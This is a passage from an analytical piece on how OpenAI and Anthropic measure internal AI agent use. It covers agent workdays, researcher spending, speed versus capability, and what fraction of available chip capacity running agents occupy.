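None of these measurements isolates thinking speed. When Anthropic's progress doubles, its models have become more capable, its staff run more of them, and some may run faster, all in the same year. The staff's estimate of 12 also combines these three changes. OpenAI measures agent workdays in clock hours, so an agent that writes 750 tokens per second for eight hours counts the same as one that writes 60. If OpenAI moved all its agents to hardware that let them finish the same tasks five times as fast, the number of agent workdays would fall by four fifths.

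The spending figures are also hard to interpret. The median researcher's daily use rose about fourfold, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while average agent running time per researcher rose only 1.8-fold, from 3.1 workdays to 5.7. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that an hour of agent time became more expensive. Researchers may have switched to a larger model or chosen fast modes, or their agents may have processed more text per hour. Only a switch to fast modes would be evidence that OpenAI's researchers think speed is worth paying for.

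A few observations suggest that quicker answers help. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. A researcher who used to wait for a colleague to reply can now ask an agent and carry on. OpenAI's staff also report testing experimental tools in one day instead of several. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so faster work is only part of the explanation.

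The figures are more informative about concentration. If OpenAI has 10,000 people in its research organisation and chips for 13 million agents, as assumed earlier, 5.7 agent workdays per person would amount to 57,000 agents. That is about 0.4% of the number the chips could run, roughly twice the share in August. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point in the day, and over a tenth had at least 16. Even if all 10,000 kept 16 agents busy for a full working day, including agents started by other agents, the total would be 160,000, or a little over 1% of capacity.
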